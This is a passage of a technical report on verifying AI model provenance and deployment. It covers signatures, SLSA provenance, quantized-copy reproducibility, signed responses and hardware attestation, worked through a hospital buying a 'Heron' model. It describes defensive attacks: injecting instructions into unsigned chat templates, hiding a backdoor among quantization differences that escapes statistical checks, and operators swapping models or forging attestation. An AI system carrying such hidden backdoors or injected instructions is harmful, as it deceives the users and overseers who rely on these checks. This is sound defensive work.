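A Sigstore signature is no stronger than the login behind it. An attacker who takes over the employee's account can obtain a genuine certificate and sign a tampered copy of Heron. NIST's Authentication Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade logins, therefore matter here too.

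### What a downloader checks, and in what order

CoSAI advises downloaders to settle the question of identity before they look at the files. The operator that downloads Heron would go through these steps:

1. Compare the signer's identity with a list of signers it has decided to trust.
2. Check the signature on the manifest and, for a Sigstore signature, the proof that the log contains the signing.
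3. Recompute the hash of each file on its disk and compare it with the manifest.
4. Compare any other signed information with its own rules, for instance a rule against models trained on certain data.

The downloader has to tell the verification software which signer to trust, because a valid signature alone shows only that somebody signed the files. For its Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* page gives an IBM email address and the IBM login service that must have verified it.

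The downloader also needs a reliable source for that identity. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* has downloaders fetch the company's certificate from the service that hosts the models. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so a careful downloader would compare the certificate with a copy obtained earlier or from another source.

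CoSAI advises checking model files right after download and again just before loading them, since someone could change them on disk in between. Even the second check covers only the files, not what the machine holds in memory an hour later. Verifying the memory requires a measurement by the chip itself.

### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and says it is the first major model hub to do so. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but labels the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google's security team built with Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing models and datasets. In the prototype, Kaggle signs each model during upload under the uploader's account and records the signing in Sigstore's log.

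Hugging Face has long let users sign the models they upload with keys they manage themselves. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reported that few did, probably because managing the keys took effort and slowed down uploads. Newer tools remove much of that work, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that open model hubs rarely have signatures covering a whole release. The hospital therefore can't count on finding a signature for the model it prefers, and may have to ask the developer for one or settle for matching hashes at Tier 1.

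### Valid signatures on the wrong files

Suppose an attacker registers an account named "Heron-Labs-Official" on a model hub and uploads an altered copy of Heron. If the hub signs every upload under the uploader's account, the altered model gets a valid signature. The Kaggle prototype restricts who may sign on behalf of an organisation, which stops the attacker from signing as the real developer, but the downloader still has to know which account is the developer's.

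An honest signer can also be the wrong party to support the claim. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in its own catalogue, which downloaders check with NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check shows that NVIDIA published those files. To support the claim that Meta released them, the hospital would have to trust that NVIDIA copied them accurately or find a signature from Meta.

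A valid signature from the right developer can also be on the wrong model. The developer of Heron may sign Heron 70B, Heron 8B and last year's Heron with the same identity. If an operator presents the 8B files as the 70B model, the signature check succeeds because the developer did sign them. According to Sigstore, the signature covers file paths and hashes, and signed model cards (the documents that describe a model) were still planned in October 2025. So the hospital should compare the root hash with the one the developer gives for that exact release.

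*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes a common practice in which publishers sign a model's weights but not its chat template or other auxiliary files. An attacker can then add instructions to the template, which shapes every prompt, without changing the signed weights. Signing the whole release blocks this attack if the operator also checks the whole release when running the model.

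### Signed records of how a model was made

A matching hash doesn't tell the hospital how the developer made Heron or how well it performs. CoSAI sorts signed claims about a model into three kinds, all of which include the identity of whoever makes them:

- An integrity claim states that a model has a particular hash.
- A provenance claim states that someone made the model by a particular process from particular inputs, such as a base model and a dataset.
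- A generic property claim states that the model has some other property, such as a certain score on a test.

In this report's terms, an integrity claim supports an artifact claim, and a provenance claim supports a lineage claim. In each case, the signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it. If the developer signs a statement that Heron scored 92% on a medical test, the hospital still has to decide whether to believe the developer. CoSAI acknowledges this and leaves consumers to choose whom to trust and to withdraw that trust from anyone who signs something false.

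CoSAI also describes three steps of maturity. An organisation starts by signing each model as a sealed package. It then links signatures, so that the signature on a fine-tuned model leads back to the one on its base model. At the last step, it signs structured records of how it developed the model, which other organisations can check automatically against their own rules. These steps grade how much an organisation signs, while the working tiers grade how hard its statements would be to fake.

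Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) comes closer to that by grading signed provenance statements, which record how someone built a piece of software. Its *Build* levels are as follows.

| Build level | Requirement | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes and missing documentation |
| L2 | A signed record, generated by a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
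| L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

The developer of Heron could apply the same levels to training by treating the training run as the build. At L1, it would keep a record of the base model, data and code. At L2, the hosted platform would produce and sign that record, and at L3, the platform would also have to resist interference during the run. Sigstore has a separate project that generates such records for models on GitHub's and Google's build services. The levels grade the build process, so a hardened platform could correctly record that the developer trained Heron on poisoned data.

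An attack in May 2026 showed how an intruder can obtain a genuine record for malicious software. According to SLSA (2026), attackers compromised 84 package files belonging to TanStack, a family of web programming libraries, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI developer Mistral. The packages contained code, not model weights. The attackers took a login token from the memory of TanStack's build machine and used it to sign through Sigstore, so the resulting records looked exactly like legitimate ones. They did not need a long-lived key or a maintainer's password.

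SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, called the TanStack attack the first documented attack of its kind to ship malware with valid L3 provenance. It concluded that provenance proves which pipeline built a package but not that the package is safe. SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but the build platform had never met the L3 isolation requirements. A valid signature doesn't show whether the platform meets the level people attribute to it, so someone has to assess the platform separately. A public log would have listed the false signings under TanStack's usual identity, so only someone who compared the log with the planned releases could have spotted them.

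### Making training and fine-tuning checkable

Fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face list a parent model, and even fewer list their training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models there and found that only 7.1% listed a training dataset.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that every model must pass before an organisation trains on it or deploys it. The developer would sign claims about the data versions, code, software environment, training settings and logs, and link them to the model's hash. The developer would also sign claims about the release, such as its file format and malware scan results. The gate checks this evidence and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In one example, a team downloads a model with no identified signer, in a format that can run code as it loads. The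 gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. Tan and colleagues present a design and a test plan but no results yet, and they acknowledge that such checks can't reliably find a backdoor in the weights.

Other proposals cover more of a model's history. *Sentry* (2025) uses Sigstore's signature structure for datasets as well as models. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a linked series of signed records, starting with the training data. The developer would hash every training document and combine the hashes into one signed value. The signed record for the weights would include the hash of the training record, and the records for quantization, deployment and individual responses would each refer back to the one before. Sharif submitted the proposal as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards.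 It is not an adopted standard, and that version expired in October 2026.

An auditor could follow such a chain from a response back to the data, but the links show only that the signers claimed the steps were connected. A developer could sign the hashes of a clean, licensed dataset and train on something else. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is still no efficient way to tie training data cryptographically to the resulting model.

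*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) tries to close this gap for fine-tuning with zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its private inputs. Signed provenance would establish which datasets the developer was allowed to use, and the proof would establish which batches it actually used and how they changed the weights. This could be Tier 3 evidence for a lineage claim because it wouldn't rely on the developer's honesty about the training run, although the description of the dataset would still come from whoever signed it.

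### Quantized copies break the link

Quantizing a model, for example by rounding Heron's weights to 4 bits, produces a file with a different hash, so the developer's signature on the original file does not cover it. Volunteers or companies with no connection to the developer often do the quantizing.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether an outsider could bridge this gap by repeating the quantization and getting the same file. In August 2026 they examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. Of the 198 with usable files, none recorded everything their checking procedure required, and none recorded the full set-up used to build the quantizing software. The original weights and calibration data (measurements that guide the rounding) appeared to be obtainable for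 up to 148 of them.

The quantization set-up matters because the same weights and the same nominal method can produce different files. The quantizer searches for a scale for each block of weights. Some computers round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice, and this tiny difference can change which scale the quantizer chooses. Liu and Tsai quantized one model with default software on two types of computer, and three of the four formats they tried produced different files. When they changed one compiler setting, all four matched. The setting barely changed perplexity, a measure of prediction error, which was 10.750 with it and 10.744 without.

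They then tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories. With only the information on the model pages, one file matched. Seven matched on one type of computer once they used the right compiler setting and the exact precision of each part of the model, which the published file records. When they recomputed the calibration data from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new values changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A publisher who wants others to check a quantized file therefore has to supply the calibration data it used.

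A quantizer's signature on its own file doesn't help much because, as Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest quantizer can sign a file with a backdoor as easily as a clean one. A checker also can't simply accept small differences from an honest rebuild. In a model with 1.1 billion weights at that precision, an attacker could hide about two million small edits among the differences that honest computers produce. In one test, Liu and Tsai altered the model so that it completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical measures detected the change.

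Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest of every input, so that independent parties can rebuild the file and publish whether their copy matches. This detects tampering during quantization, provided honest rebuilds always give the same result. It doesn't detect an attack in which someone has altered the original weights to misbehave only after quantization, because an honest rebuild reproduces the attack. Liu and Tsai tested only quantization on CPUs, and formats made on GPUs may not allow exact rebuilding.

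This affects the hospital because its contract permits Heron at 16 or 8 bits. The simplest solution is for the developer to publish and sign an 8-bit version and for the contract to list its hash. If the operator makes its own 8-bit copy, the artifact claim for that copy depends on trusting the operator unless someone else can rebuild it.

### Signing the response

A signed model file doesn't show which model produced a particular summary, so some proposals add signatures to the responses as well. One of these is *AEX* (Guan, 2026), short for "attestation extension" but unrelated to hardware attestation. It adds a signed record to the responses of an ordinary model service without changing the rest of the message.

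When the hospital's software sends a patient's notes, it asks for a signed record. It can include a nonce, a random value meant for one use, and can mark the record as required, so that a service unable to provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer. The service sends back the summary with a record containing a hash of the request, a hash of the response, the signer's name and a signature. The hospital recomputes both hashes, checks the signature against the signer's published key, and confirms that it trusts that signer. The check fails if the notes or the summary were altered on the way.

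The software between the hospital and the model often makes harmless changes to a request, such as adding a tracking number, so the hospital can choose to protect the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. With the last option, the hash also covers which of those fields were absent, so a gateway can't fill in a field the hospital left out without being detected.

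Many services send a long answer in pieces as the model writes it. AEX links the pieces in a chain of hashes. Let H be a hash function, r the hash of the hospital's request, and e the hash of the request as finally processed (equal to r if nothing changed). Leaving out some fixed labels, the chain for pieces C₁ to Cₙ is

c₀ = H(r, e), and cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, H(i, Cᵢ)) for i = 1, …, n.

The service signs the last value, cₙ. Each value depends on the one before, so removing, changing or reordering a piece gives a different cₙ. If the connection breaks before the signed value arrives, the hospital knows the answer may be incomplete. This alone might make signing worthwhile when a summary lists allergies on its last line.

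Guan built a prototype with a simulated model on a single computer. All 100 measured runs passed verification, and the median time to verify a response was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. Guan has not tested it on a commercial service or a real network.

### A gateway that passes signed responses on

The hospital buys through a gateway, which may add instructions to the hospital's requests or edit the answers. Under AEX, each trusted intermediary that changes a request signs a receipt linking the request's hash before the change to its hash afterward. The receipts must form an unbroken chain from the hospital's request to the one the operator processed. Receipts for changed answers work the same way, starting with the operator's signature on its original output.

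This gives the hospital more evidence than a signature from the gateway alone would. A receipt signed by the operator shows that the operator produced an answer to this request, and the later receipts show who changed it, but not necessarily how. The hospital may see only hashes of the intermediate versions, and the gateway could truthfully record that it altered the summary without disclosing that it removed the allergies.

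Some protections in NIST's Federation Assurance Levels (FALs) have close parallels here. AEX ties each record to a particular request, just as an identity provider addresses an assertion to a particular website. The nonce prevents an intermediary from answering today's request with last week's signed summary, as long as the hospital's software never reuses a nonce. Because anyone can publish a working key, Guan also requires the hospital to decide which signers to trust, much as FAL2 requires a prior agreement.

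AEX has no equivalent of FAL3, where the person logging in also gives the website direct proof. The hospital can verify the signer's statement but gets no separate evidence from the model. Guan states that a dishonest signer defeats the scheme, and that AEX does not prove which weights ran or that nobody added hidden instructions.

An AEX record also has no equivalent of the IAL in an assertion, so it doesn't show how well anyone verified the model's name. The signature covers the name "Heron 70B" if it appears in the response, but the signer may have copied that name from a settings file. Following NIST's rule for a missing IAL, the hospital should treat a model name in an AEX record as Tier 0 evidence of which model ran, even though the signature is valid.

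Under Sharif's draft, each signed response would include a hash of the model's weights and may include a hash of the prompt. But customers checking a response don't have to compare the weights' hash with a known good value. Those who skip that step learn which key signed the response, but not whether the weights were Heron's. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system yet signed individual responses in this way.

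### When the operator signs a false statement

If the operator serves Heron 8B but signs each summary together with the published hash of Heron 70B, the hospital's checks of the signer, signature, prompt and hash all pass. No improvement to the signature format would change this, because the operator controls both the key and the statement it signs.

Signing can still catch honest mistakes if the operator's software computes the hash from the files it loads. A forgotten rule that sends overflow traffic to another model would then produce records whose hash doesn't match the expected model. If the software instead copies the hash from a settings file, every record will repeat the mistake.

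The signature also gives the hospital evidence if the operator's claim turns out to be false. If an inspector or a former employee shows that the operator had only Heron 8B on its machines in June, the hospital can produce thousands of signed summaries from that month labelled with a different model. The operator can't say that the gateway mislabelled them or that the hospital invented them. The risk of being exposed this way may deter a company with a reputation and a contract to lose, but it would do less to deter one that expects nobody to check.

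On the working scale, signing can therefore raise an artifact or lineage claim to Tier 2. The artifact claim reaches Tier 3 if the hospital downloads the files and checks the developer's signature itself.

An operator can also meet the formal requirements of Tier 2 for a deployment or output claim by signing the exact hash of the weights, but anyone relying on the claim still has to trust the operator. For its deployment claim, the hospital needs evidence signed with a key that the operator can't use to sign whatever it likes.

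## Hardware attestation of the weights that are running

Makers of processors and GPUs (the chips that run most large models) build secret keys into some of their products. A chip with such a key can sign reports on what it has loaded, so the hospital may not have to rely on the operator's signature. The operator owns or rents the chip but has no ordinary way to make it sign a false report.

### Protected environments

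On an ordinary server, the administrator can read and change everything in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. AI services commonly use a type of TEE called a confidential virtual machine, a complete simulated computer running on a larger server. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the server's operating system never holds, and it detects tampering. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

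NVIDIA added a matching mode to its GPUs with the H100 generation. In this mode, the GPU blocks the rest of the server from accessing part of its memory and encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the GPU also needs a confidential virtual machine on the processor to hold the code and data before they reach the GPU. A report on Heron therefore needs one part from the processor and one from the GPU.

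Companies mostly sell these environments as a way to hide customers' data from the operator, which the hospital would also want for its patient records. Remote attestation is the useful feature for checking a model's identity, because it gives a distant party signed evidence from the hardware of what it is running.

### One check from start to finish

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the roles in such a check. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier examines the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches to the verifier that the chip can produce trustworthy evidence. A reference value provider, often the software's publisher, gives the verifier the measurements that the expected software should produce.

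Here the operator's server is the attester and the hospital is the relying party. The hospital can run the verifier itself or use an outside service. Intel describes two independent verifiers for an Intel processor paired with an NVIDIA GPU: Intel Trust Authority for the processor and NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service for the GPU.

A check of the hospital's service would go as follows:

1. When the operator starts the virtual machine, the processor hashes the software in its startup image. According to *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential virtual machines in large groups, the measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and the initial files. The processor computes it before the operating system starts running.
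2. The hospital's software sends a fresh nonce.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the nonce together. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write this as σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce), where the signing key is a secret that the hardware protects.
4. The GPU signs its own report, which has room for 64 hashes of components such as firmware and settings. It derives the signing key from a secret fixed during manufacture and from measurements of its firmware.
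5. The verifier checks each signature and follows the chain of certificates up to the chip maker. It starts from its own copy of the chip maker's root certificate, because an attacker might have tampered with the copy on the server. It also asks whether the maker has revoked any certificate in the chain.
6. The verifier compares the firmware versions and measurements with the reference values. A single changed byte in the measured software gives a different hash, so the comparison fails.
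7. The hospital receives the result and applies its own rules, for example that it will send no records to a machine with outdated firmware.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways of delivering the result. The relying party can pass the evidence to a verifier, as an employer orders a background check. Alternatively, the attester can get a signed result from the verifier in advance and show it to many relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport. The second way is convenient for an operator with thousands of customers, but the machine may have changed since the verifier signed the result.

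The nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the hospital sent its request, but not when the chip took the measurement. Birkholz and colleagues note that a signed value may be much older than its signature, and that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence. A measurement taken at startup in June and signed in August describes the machine as it was in June. The environment's software therefore has to prevent later changes or record them.

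### Why a valid report may not cover the weights

All these checks can succeed while the server runs Heron 8B in place of Heron 70B. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that the launch measurement covers only the initial state of the environment. The server normally loads Heron 70B's 140 gigabytes of weights from disk after startup, when the processor has finished measuring.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists about 30 items that its verifier can report, including the GPU model, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is enabled and whether the nonce matches. None of them concerns a model's weights. The verifier checks the GPU's measurements against reference values that NVIDIA generates along with its driver and firmware, so the check covers NVIDIA's software and not the customer's.

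The operator can close this gap by having the server program, which the processor measures at startup, hash each weight file as it loads. The program then places the hash where the chip will sign it. Imamura lists three places for it: a field in the report that software can fill in, a protected register, or a log that such a register protects.

Software can't overwrite this register and can only extend it. If r is the current value and h is the hash of the next file, the new value is

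r′ = H(r, h).

The register's final value depends on every file and the order in which they were loaded, so the operator can't erase an earlier entry. The verifier gets the list of files, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the signed value.

The hospital can then compare the weights' hash with the one the developer signed for Heron 70B. It has to trust the server program to hash the real weights and report the result accurately, so somebody needs to read the program. If the program is open source and gives the same measurement whenever anyone builds it, the hospital or an auditor can inspect it and calculate the expected measurement. If the program is secret, a matching measurement proves only that some program with that hash is running. Imamura proposes auditing secret code automatically inside a protected environment, which would sign the results without revealing the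 code.

The same limit applies to secret weights. A hash of a closed model identifies the model but doesn't show how it behaves. An evaluator can still use the hash to check whether the public service runs the same model the evaluator tested.

Someone could also replace the weights between hashing and loading if a program hashes a file, closes it, and then reopens it by name to load it. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a loader that hashes the bytes in memory and passes those same bytes to the software that runs the model. It treats the tokenizer and configuration files the same way. The tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on a CPU, so they don't show how well the approach works for a model the size of Heron.

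A matching hash of the weight file also doesn't prove that the model ran at the file's precision. A server can load the signed 16-bit file, hash it and then round the weights to 4 bits in memory. The hospital's contract doesn't allow 4 bits, so the attestation report has to cover both the file and the setting that controls rounding.

### Tying each response to the environment

A hardware report shows which model is loaded, but the hospital also wants to know which model wrote a particular summary. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes this gap for small devices. Ordinary attestation shows which software is installed but does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards. A stronger form, proof of execution, also shows that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output.

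A large service can get a similar result with a private key that exists only inside the protected environment. When the server program starts, it generates a new key pair and puts the hash of the public key in the hardware report, next to the hash of the weights. For each request, the program uses the private key to sign the prompt, the response and the weights' hash. The hospital checks the hardware report once to learn which public key belongs to the environment. After that, it needs only a quick signature check for each summary.

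The key also stops the operator from borrowing another machine's report. Without it, an operator could keep one honest machine to answer attestation requests and serve the hospital from a cheaper one. The honest machine's chip would sign the hospital's nonce correctly, and everything in its report would be true. The cheaper machine doesn't have the key, so it can't sign the summaries it produces.

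*KNOX* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that use separate models to plan, act and judge the result. Each step produces a record that a model with a given weights hash generated a given output from a given input, inside a protected virtual machine paired with an attested GPU. This prevents anyone from secretly replacing the judge, for example, with a more lenient model.

The signed record looks much like the operator's signed responses under AEX, the format for signing API responses, but the operator can't use this key to sign a statement of its choosing. Only the measured program can sign with the key, and the hospital or its auditor can read that program.

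### What remains unmeasured

The hospital's deployment claim also covers precision and added instructions, which standard reports may not include. The table shows which parts of the service are usually missing from the report and how the operator could add them.

| Part of the service | In a standard report? | How to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and programs in the startup image | Yes, in the processor's part | Already covered |
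| GPU firmware and driver | Yes, in the GPU's part | Already covered |
| Weights loaded after startup | No | The measured server program hashes them as they load |
| Precision, sampling settings, safety filters | Only if the startup image fixes them | The server program adds a hash of its settings |
| System prompt | Only if the startup image fixes it | The program signs a hash of the full text the model received |
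| Adapters loaded later | No | The program hashes each adapter before attaching it |
| Routing before the request arrives | No | The hospital rejects responses that lack the environment's signature |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing its original files. The usual kind, called LoRA, alters the calculation in a layer from W₀h to

W₀h + λB(Ah),

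where h is the layer's input, W₀ holds the original weights, A and B are two much smaller matrices and λ sets the strength of the change. The hash of W₀ stays the same whatever A and B contain. An operator can therefore prove that it loaded Heron 70B while serving a fine-tuned version, which the hospital's contract counts as a different model. The loader in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* extends its check to adapters. It decrypts them only in protected memory and checks their hash, shape and strength before attaching them.

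A service may also let the operator add instructions to each request. A report on what the machine loaded at startup never includes these instructions. The signature on the response can cover them, but if it covers only a hash of the full prompt, the hospital needs the prompt's text to know what the operator added.

Routing is the hardest gap for an outsider to see because it happens before the request reaches the protected environment. A gateway could send the hospital's requests to the attested machine during the day and to a cheaper model elsewhere at night. Both the gateway and the operator could still show valid reports for the attested machine. If the hospital's software treats a missing signature as a minor error, it would accept the cheaper model's summaries.

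### Services and slowdown in 2025 and 2026

Several companies sold attested inference in 2026. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as providers that use protected environments to stand out from competitors. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier published white papers on it. The market is still small. Providers with protected environments handle 0.5% or less of the traffic on OpenRouter, a large gateway that processes about 25 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day.

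Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added this protection to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer its own installation. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the models, so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log, export or leak data.

These services mainly promise privacy. A provider can show that its code keeps prompts secret without identifying the model, so a customer who cares about identity should ask whether the report includes a hash of the weights and whether the environment signs each response. Published code helps answer both questions because a reader can see how it loads the weights. Miller also describes public logs that preserve reports and code changes. Such a log would support a claim about a whole period, such as the one in the hospital's contract for June to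 August, better than a few checks on chosen days.

Protected environments also have a mixed record on privacy. In 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, and Miller reports that Phala, an attested provider, was apparently among them. Three is too few to compare attested providers with others, but the case is a reason to examine the code in the environment and the systems around it before relying on a provider's claim to be "attested".

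The published slowdown from confidential computing is small when engineers configure the system well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with protection on and off, using one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, whose name suggests it would benefit from a low figure, but they describe their set-up in detail and report the bad results too.

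| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs serving a model with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs serving the same model | About 3% |
| One GPU, standard software with default settings | About 35–39% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% |

The calculations run at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from encrypted communication, including commands from the processor to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer. Standard software may send well over a hundred commands for every step in writing an answer. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, each step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it. Bundling the whole step into one recorded sequence reduced this to 1.04 times as long. With several GPUs, the chips also have to encrypt the data they exchange, and that slowdown is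 harder to remove.

A 3% slowdown is minor next to what an operator could save by serving Heron 8B, so running costs are a weak reason for refusing to provide reports. The measurements exclude startup and attestation time, which matters to a service that starts new machines whenever demand rises. They also apply only to NVIDIA's hardware. As *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes, this kind of attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a developer that serves its models on those can't offer the same evidence.

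### Weight Custody Manifest

If a customer insists on running a closed model on its own machines, the developer wants to be sure that only approved software can use the weights. To address this, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) in September 2026. It is an open specification, still in developer preview.

The developer and the custodian of the decryption key both sign a manifest that identifies the weights and lists the measurements of approved server software. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a customer's machine then obtains the key. The machine receives the weights in encrypted form and asks a key broker for a single-use challenge. It returns hardware evidence tied to that challenge, to a measurement of the running software and to a temporary key. The broker checks the signatures,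 revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the decryption key so that only the machine that supplied the evidence can read it. If there is a mismatch, the machine gets no key.

Approval can also expire. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains that the protected software must renew its permission regularly. If it doesn't, it must stop serving and erase the key. This resembles the repeated logins that NIST requires, but the specification alone can't ensure that a particular product erases the key.

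OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the customer's software together in one ordinary program, with synthetic hardware evidence and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one, which shows that the decision rule works. The 91 checks in the public test suite use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of the GPUs. None of this shows that the system resists a real customer with real hardware.

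WCM would help the hospital only indirectly. It lets a developer control which machines can unlock a model's weights, but an operator holding the key could still answer the hospital with some other model. The hospital would need the weights' hash and a signature on each response as well. Heron is also open-weight, so locking its weights would serve no purpose.

Siddique adds that an approved measurement identifies software but doesn't show that it is safe. An approved program that can export the weights can still export them after attestation.

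### Attacks on the chips

Attestation depends on secret keys staying inside the hardware, but researchers have shown that attackers can extract them. TEE.fail, an attack that Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed in 2025, recovers the keys that current protected environments use to sign attestation reports. The attacker needs physical access to the server and, according to Imamura, equipment costing under a thousand dollars.

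An operator who stole the processor's key could forge a report with the correct software measurement and Heron 70B's hash while running anything. The GPU's genuine report would not expose this because it doesn't cover the weights. A more careful verifier would not help either, since, as Pogorelec points out about WCM, a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it. Revocation helps only after someone discovers the theft.

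Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks of this kind fall outside the protection they promise for their products. But Gu and colleagues write that the threat model for these systems includes an attacker who has physical access to the host machine and may read its memory, and excludes only denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package. A customer who reads that a product protects against the operator may reasonably expect this to cover an operator who opens the machine.

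Other weaknesses can be exploited without physical access. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in AMD's and Intel's protected environments that the makers had to fix with firmware updates, so a verifier must check firmware versions as well as signatures. After an update, the chip maker can revoke the old version so that reports from machines still using it fail verification.

Gu and colleagues also examined the connection between the processor and an NVIDIA H100. They found that some of the control information is unencrypted, which reveals activity to a hostile host and might let it interfere with the order of commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. Because much of NVIDIA's system is closed, they could not assess some paths, including the one ordinary GPU programs use to send their work. Their findings don't demonstrate that an operator could substitute a model this way.

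### Where hardware attestation falls on the scale

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three factors that determine how strong a hardware report is: the design of the protected environment, how current the reference values are, and how much the relying party trusts the chip maker's attestation service. Because of the physical attacks, it also matters who has physical access to the machine.

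Suppose the hospital's operator rents protected machines from a large cloud company. The operator controls the software but can't enter the data centre. The cloud company can enter it, but earns the same rent whether the operator runs Heron 70B or a smaller model. A report that covers the weights and settings is then Tier 3 evidence for the deployment claim, because it holds even if the operator wants to deceive. If the environment also signs each response with its own key, the output claim reaches Tier 3 too. Imamura recommends a neutral host for much the same reason when a developer audits its own code.

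If the operator owns the building, the hospital should count the same report as Tier 2. The operator has the access to extract a key and a motive to do it, since the savings from running a smaller model could quickly repay the cost. The report is still better than an ordinary signature from the operator, because faking it takes deliberate tampering by someone with technical skill. It also protects against network intruders and employees who never touch the servers. If an engineer loads the wrong release by mistake, the report will contain the wrong hash.

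The hospital therefore needs to know where the machine is, but a standard report shows only that the chip is genuine. For a similar problem, Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier accept only specific devices, or only devices that a chosen endorser has listed, instead of every chip from a manufacturer. A cloud company could publish such a list for the machines in its own data centres. The hospital would then have to trust the company to keep the list accurate and the data centres physically secure.

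The design is similar to the login devices with non-exportable keys that NIST requires at AAL3. Birkholz and colleagues use such devices as an example of the same principle, that the owner of a device must not be able to extract its attestation key and forge evidence. Ruth, the pharmacist, has good reason to keep her key secret, but the operator might profit from copying the key in its own server. The chip therefore has to resist attacks by the operator, who has unlimited time with it and no witnesses.

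The evaluator testing a closed model has the hardest case because the developer is also the operator. If the developer also owns its data centres, both of the hardware reports the evaluator needs could fall to Tier 2. The evaluator could ask the developer to run the tests and the public service on a neutral company's machines, but a developer that serves millions of people from its own data centres is unlikely to move the public service. The evaluator would then need evidence, such as a cryptographic proof, that doesn't depend on a chip in the developer's possession.

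## Proofs and recomputation for a single output

An operator that owns its servers might extract the keys from its chips, so a relying party may want evidence for an output claim that doesn't depend on hardware. One option is a zero-knowledge proof. The operator commits to a set of weights once, then sends a proof with each response that those weights produced it, without revealing them. Another option is recomputation, where someone who holds the weights runs the request again and compares the results. Recomputation takes far less computation than generating a proof, but the checker needs a copy of the weights and has to allow for small numerical differences.

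### How a proof of inference works

Suppose the operator wants to prove that Heron 70B wrote a summary. Systems differ in detail, but the main steps are these:

1. The operator converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. Models normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary from run to run, and a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer.
2. It hashes the weights in pieces, then hashes the hashes together until only a short value remains. It publishes this value as the commitment.
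3. It runs the model on the hospital's prompt, records every intermediate number, and commits to this record in the same way.
4. It expresses each step of the calculation as an equation between recorded numbers. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, it shows that each result appears in a fixed table.
5. It tests the equations at random points. The random numbers come from hashing everything the operator has committed to so far, so the operator can't choose convenient ones and the hospital doesn't have to supply them.
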